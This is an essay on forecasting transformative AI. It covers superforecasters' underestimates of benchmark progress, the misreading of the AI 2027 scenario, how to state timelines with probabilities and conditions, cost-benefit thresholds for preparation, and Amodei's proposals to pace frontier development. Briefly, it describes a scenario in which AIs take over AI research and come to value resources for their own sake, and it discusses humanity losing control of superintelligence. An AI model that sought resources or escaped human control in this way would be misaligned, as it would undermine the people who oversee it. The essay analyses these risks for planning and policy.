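Superforecasters gave low probabilities to four AI benchmark results that later occurred: 2.3%, 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201, or about one in 32,000, and we could safely conclude that something was wrong with the forecasters' methods. But the same models and training methods produced all four results. If a single burst of progress drove them, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, or one in 43, which is still a bad result for the forecasters but could be bad luck.

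Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that experts on forecasting disagree about why forecasts have underestimated AI since 2022. Some regard the underestimates as one large mistake, because AI's abilities all tend to improve together, and they expect future forecasts to be more accurate. Others suspect that the usual method of superforecasters, starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting a little, fails in AI. In that case, people who reason from a big idea, such as the steady returns from larger training runs, would keep doing better. Four years of results from one boom are not enough to show which view is right, and the answer matters a great deal for forecasts of 2027 to 2029.

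### From underestimates to dates

Most forecasters expected too little progress, so it is reasonable, up to a point, to think transformative AI will come sooner than they say. If the institute's panel predicts the score on a programming test a year from now, the actual score will probably be higher.

But many forecasters have already made this correction, and making it again would count the same evidence twice. Todd explains that in early 2025 he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, because nobody could tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. He says he had fixed this by the end of the year, and his forecasts then became more accurate. Kokotajlo's group moved its dates later during 2025, when progress fell behind its scenario, and then earlier in 2026. Forecasters who revise their dates this often are responding to the evidence, but nobody can say whether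 their latest dates are still too late.

The record is also much better on test scores than on the economy. Revenue has grown faster than nearly everyone predicted, which is the best evidence that AI's usefulness is rising along with its scores. But the roughly $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July is only about a third of one percent of America's annual output. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on total output or employment by now, and he agrees there have been none. Cautious forecasts have been right so far on the questions closest to transformation. That is weak evidence too, since people who expect transformation in 2028 did not expect to see much of it in 2026.

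In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If fast progress on tests favoured short timelines, they should have scored better. This can happen because, as Erdil shows, a forecaster can expect high test scores and still doubt that they mean much for real work. In the 2022 tournament, too, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

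How much the record should change a forecast also depends on the original forecast. The experts on the institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Suppose they are as wrong about AGI as respondents were about revenue in 2025, and everything happens twice as fast as they expect. Their 24-year wait would shrink to 12, moving the median to 2038. That matches Ord's median for transformative AI but is still nine years after a short-range forecaster's deadline of 2029. The median would move to 2029 only if AI progressed about eight times as fast as the experts expect, and the record of the past two years shows no error of that size across the whole range of work that people do.

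## How to state uncertain timing, and what to do without a plan

Even an accurate forecast does little good if people misunderstand it. Many people misunderstood *AI 2027*, a detailed story by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. They took the year in the title as the date the group was predicting.

### How people read AI 2027

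When the group began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. When they published in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year, but neither thought AGI would probably arrive by then.

On the day AI 2027 was launched, Alexander, who helped write it, described it to Patel as "our scenario trying to forecast the next few years of AI progress", so it was both a story and a prediction. The columnist Ross Douthat, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, said the forecast suggested that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us". The word "may" accurately conveyed the uncertainty, but people will remember the year more easily.

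At the end of 2025, the group published a new model with later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the "doom timeline" had slipped by about three years. Isshiki (一色, 2026) put the delay at about four years in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article for a Japanese technology site, and called the original forecast close to fortune-telling. Lifland and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had never been confident of 2027. They listed their past medians for AGI.

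| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median shifted later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Press articles therefore got the size of the change roughly right, but many got the starting point wrong.

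Some of the confusion arose because several articles compared the group's old most likely year with a different kind of number, the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. That date need not be the median of the model's forecast. Suppose AGI requires two stages of research, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. With both stages at their median of two years, the total is four. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take ten years or more, so the median total is ten. The group admits that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

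In November 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again, and Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. If it does, the title AI 2027 will look prophetic, and if it doesn't, many people will write the group off, as Ord warned in his Forethought essay. He thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining. Neither reaction would fairly judge people whose medians were 2028 and 2031 when they published. But they put a year in the title, which far more people will hear than will read the caveats.

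### What a usable forecast contains

When somebody predicts "AGI in two or three years", the first thing to ask is Mowshowitz's question, "time until what?" People give timelines for when an AI will have some ability, when humans will no longer be needed in AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone will be dead. These dates could be years apart.

Even specialists leave this unclear. In November Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and others asked what losing control meant. An OpenAI employee known as roon said that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something milder, such as a gradual loss of influence. The AI Futures Project's list of Kokotajlo's AGI medians has a similar problem, since it includes both a 2020 estimate for a "point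 of no return" and a 2023 estimate for the automation of remote jobs.

The claim also needs a probability. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027, but in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research asks how likely the company thinks this is, because only some of its statements, such as "we expect", sound like more than 50%. Redwood adds that judging the prediction could take longer if companies keep their best systems to themselves. Redwood's own forecast for early 2027, which is easier to check, is that AI will succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a skilled research engineer at an AI company a full working day.

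A probability for a single date is not enough for planning. Two people could both give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, but one might give it 85% by 2032 and the other only 50% by 2040. An official deciding whether to fund a six-year research programme needs to know which forecast to believe, and she can't tell from the 2029 figure.

People easily drop the conditions when they repeat a forecast. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control of AI in a couple of years unless they substantially slow down the AI companies. He could make that conditional forecast and still believe that people will probably keep control, if he thought a slowdown likely enough.

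Listeners should also know whether a number comes from a model or from the forecaster's judgement, because the two can differ. In January 2026 Lifland's median for automated programming was about a year and a half later than his model's. His median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model, which left out the effects of automating chip research and the wider economy, had progress speeding up too slowly after programming was automated.

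Forecasters should say in advance what would change their minds. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was 1.9, most of which it attributed to AI, so readers can see that Greenblatt had reason to revise his view. Naam thinks data on real work at OpenAI and Google should move forecasts the other way. Forecasters who don't commit to a test beforehand can pick the evidence that suits them once the results are in.

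Here is how a forecaster at the end of 2026 might restate "AGI in two or three years". The numbers are invented.

> By AGI I mean an AI that can do any job people now do entirely at a computer, as well as an experienced professional and for less money. I give a 25% chance that some company will have one by the end of 2028, 40% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2031. My 80% interval runs from the end of 2027 to 2055. These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by more than a few months. I think there is a 30% chance that somebody will, which would cut my 2029 figure to 20%, so my overall figure for 2029 is 34%. These are my own judgements. My model gives 50% by the end of 2029, but it leaves out the chip shortage. If AI agents can do most week-long research tasks at AI companies without help by the end of 2027, I will raise my 40% to 60%. If they still fail at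 most day-long tasks, I will cut it to 20%.

The short version was honest, since she considers 2028 and 2029 the most likely individual years for AGI, but readers couldn't tell from it that she thinks AGI will probably take longer.

Her planned forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must also average to her current 40%. Suppose she gives each of the two test results a 30% chance and would stay at 40% if neither happened. Her expected forecast after the tests is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 40%. If it were 50%, she would be expecting to raise her forecast later and should raise it now.

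Few newspapers would print the whole statement, but a headline writer could still give about a one-in-three chance of AI that can do any desk job by the end of 2029, and add that it could easily take until the 2040s. Mowshowitz is even briefer in *AI #195*. He writes that we might have superintelligent AI researchers within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, then adds, "We also might not." He states the condition and the uncertainty clearly, but a planner would still want a probability.

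### When it will happen, how, and what to do

A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date. A scenario describes one way it could happen, and a plan sets out what people should do about it. *AI 2027* is mainly a scenario and was never meant as an exact prediction.

On AXRP, Lifland said that they chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as how fast AI would improve and how involved governments would get. Then they had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely. For example, the AIs in their story come to value resources, and other things useful for almost any goal, for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving that detail perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

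Each step added to a scenario lowers the probability of the whole scenario. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Adding a sixth step with a 15% chance lowers the total probability to 5%.

People often judge a detailed forecast more likely than a simpler one, because details make a story easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although its scenario could not happen unless the first group's did too.

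A forecast can be sound even if the scenario based on it has a low probability. Suppose the five-step scenario has a 33% chance, and all the other routes to transformative AI by the same date add 12%, for a total of 45%. If a critic shows that one of the five steps has a 40% chance instead of 80%, the scenario's probability halves to 16% and the total drops to 28%. The correction is useful, but 28% is still a sizeable risk.

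Isshiki suggests using the group's revised forecast as a thought experiment and asking what you and your organisation would do if events went that way. People have found this very hard to answer. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. He hopes AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

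Controlling superintelligence would not settle what to do with it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that many people now say they don't want to hand the future over to AI, but he argues that rejecting handover is not a plan. He thinks there will be strong pressure to hand it over once superintelligence exists, and that every known alternative looks worse in one way or another.

### Is a warning useful without a plan?

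Someone who expects transformative AI within three years may be right even if they cannot say what should happen next. Diagnosing an incurable disease is still useful, because the patient can put her affairs in order and researchers learn that there is a disease to cure. People who are good at forecasting AI may be bad at designing institutions, and if we listened only to those who could do both, we would hear very few warnings.

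A forecast can also justify looking for a plan. A government that thinks transformative AI is thirty years away has little reason to spend money now on working out how to govern it. If the government learned that there was a 30% chance of transformative AI within three years, it would have a strong reason to start, even if the forecaster had no suggestions. Mowshowitz goes further. He thinks that if nobody can find a good plan even for a superintelligence that does what people want, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence.

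The objection is that people may respond to a warning with panic rather than careful thought, or decide that whoever builds the technology first will win. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying a report in The Guardian, notes that Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview when he spoke of an AI arms race with China. This is weak evidence that the scenario encouraged a race, since the two countries were already competing, but it does suggest that a story meant as a warning reached a powerful reader who was thinking about a race.

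The same forecast date can support opposite policies, so it doesn't help anyone choose among them. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 could conclude that America must get there before China. Patel concludes from his discussion with Erdil and Kokotajlo that Americans should stop antagonising China if they will need a global treaty. Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

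False alarms also do harm. Ord worries that if transformative AI has not arrived by 2035, people who work on its dangers may have lost much of their influence because their warnings seem discredited. They would then be least able to help when the danger became real.

On balance, a warning without a plan is useful to people who can search for a plan or give others more time to find one, if the forecaster states the warning carefully and admits that it comes without a plan. It's much less useful to the general public. A person who hears only that everything will change by 2029 has no way to prepare, and may reasonably conclude there is no point in trying.

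### Hedging against an early arrival

Ord thinks governments could misuse uncertainty about dates in two ways. One is that a minister might hear that experts consider many dates credible and pick the one he likes. Ord compares him to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to his town has a 20% chance of erupting within a year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

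The other mistake is to wait for better information. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is imminent, when only crude emergency measures will still be possible. He therefore thinks choosing to wait is usually a bad decision.

He recommends hedging instead. Because the world is least prepared for an early arrival, governments, academics and civil society should put more effort into preparing for one than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety do this enough, and that some may be going further and betting on an early arrival.

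Ord uses books to show why slow projects can still make sense. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving sooner, so the book has 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. If the best quick project is worth two thirds as much as a book that has its effect in time, someone who shares Ord's estimate should write the book, since 80% is more than 67%, but someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years should choose the quick project. When a person's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, Ord guesses that it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for an early arrival.

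Mowshowitz applies a similar standard to plans. He argues that a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A safety organisation that put all its money into training doctoral students who graduate in 2031 would fail the first test, and one that spent everything on emergency work in 2027 would fail the second. Splitting the money would pass both, though the organisation would do less than if it had guessed the date correctly and spent accordingly.

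Late arrival is hard to prepare for because the world will have changed. Ord points out that by 2035 America will be two presidential terms further on, different companies may lead the field, and export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. A plan that relies on the goodwill of today's president or one company's chief executive could easily fail by then.

The volcano example makes preparation look easier than it is. The mayor knows roughly what an eruption does and that moving people out of its path works. Nobody has comparable knowledge of transformative AI, so a government that accepts Ord's argument may still not know which preparations to fund.

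### When 20% and 50% lead to the same choice

As the earlier example of a $10 billion programme showed, preparing is worthwhile if the probability *p* of transformation within three years exceeds the cost of preparing, *C*, divided by the loss it would prevent, *L*:

*p* > *C*/*L*

If preparing costs $2 billion and would prevent a $40 billion loss, it is worth the money when the probability of that loss is above 5%. Someone who puts the probability at 20% expects to save $8 billion, and someone who puts it at 50% expects to save $20 billion. Both should pay the $2 billion, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

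Erdil (about 20%) and Kokotajlo (more than 50%) are roughly in this position, and both want a serious plan. The difference between their estimates hardly matters for any measure that requires few resources and is very likely to work.

The formula assumes that the preparations will work. If they prevent the loss only with probability *q*, the threshold rises to *C*/(*qL*). The table keeps the cost at $2 billion and the loss at $40 billion.

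| Chance that preparing works | Threshold | Someone at 20% | Someone at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | prepares | prepares |
| 50% | 10% | prepares | prepares |
| 15% | 33% | does not | prepares |
| 4% | 125% | does not | does not |

In the last row, preparing isn't worth the money even if transformation is certain. The lack of a plan therefore matters more than it first seems. People who know what works can agree on what to do despite very different forecasts. If they are unsure what works, the exact probability starts to matter. If nothing is likely to work, a better forecast won't help them choose.

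A measure with large downsides, such as a long pause, also raises the threshold and can divide people in the same way. Disagreements about when to pause can also have little to do with the odds. Patel's discussion with Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, is subtitled with the quotation "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

The formula can also show when waiting is better. Suppose a government could hold off until transformation was clearly under way and then spend the same $2 billion. If the late response still prevented the whole loss, waiting would be better, because the government would spend the money only if transformation came. With a 20% chance of transformation, that would cost an average of $0.4 billion, compared with $2 billion for acting now. But if the late response prevented only a quarter of the loss, the government would lose $30 billion and spend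 $2 billion if transformation came, for an average of $6.4 billion. Ord's advice not to wait is therefore right unless warning signs come early enough for people to respond effectively.

### Amodei's request for time

If no known plan is likely to work, people can try to gain time to find a better one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to do this. He had long believed that companies could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, but the speed of progress since the summer helped convince him that investing in safety was no longer enough. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up, and to use the extra time wisely.

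In his essay, he asked for more time because he thought it would give people a better chance of making superintelligence safe. He didn't claim to know how to do that. Suppose two more years of research raised the chance that preparing works from 15% to 30%. In the $40 billion example, the threshold would fall from 33% to 17%, and someone who put the probability at 20% would now agree to prepare.

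If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, slowing its progress means that some people will die who could have lived. Amodei's own father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. The extra time has to be useful enough to justify those deaths.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei moved closer to a plan. He objected to treating AI as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the choices of the people who build and govern it change the odds. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he proposed laws that would require companies to assess the risks before they train or internally use advanced models, let independent testers examine the models, and meet safety thresholds before going further. Governments could block models they judged unsafe. He also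 suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

The waiting period could matter a lot if each advance in AI starts to speed up the research behind the next. In the earlier example, where each advance takes 80% as long as the one before, five advances take about 20 months. With a 90-day wait between advances, they would take about 32 months, and no company could make more than about four a year, however capable its models became. The delay would be shorter if researchers kept making progress with the older model during the wait, and the rule wouldn't bind developers in countries that didn't adopt it.

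Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would be easier to rely on if he said what evidence would convince him. Forecasts are also easier to use when forecasters say what would change them.

Critics consider Amodei's proposals too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good management and moderate caution are enough to make the risks acceptable, as Amodei's position requires. If Mowshowitz is right, the extra time is worth much less, because companies would use it to improve safeguards that would still be inadequate.

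By Mowshowitz's standard, a plan must also work if AI arrives early. Amodei's proposals do reasonably well if it arrives late, since Congress can relax a waiting period that turns out to be unnecessary. An early arrival is a bigger problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If Congress needed until 2028 to pass a waiting period, the law would come too late for an intelligence explosion in 2027. Until such a law passes, any delay depends on companies' choices. Anthropic has so far put off training its next model by at least six weeks.
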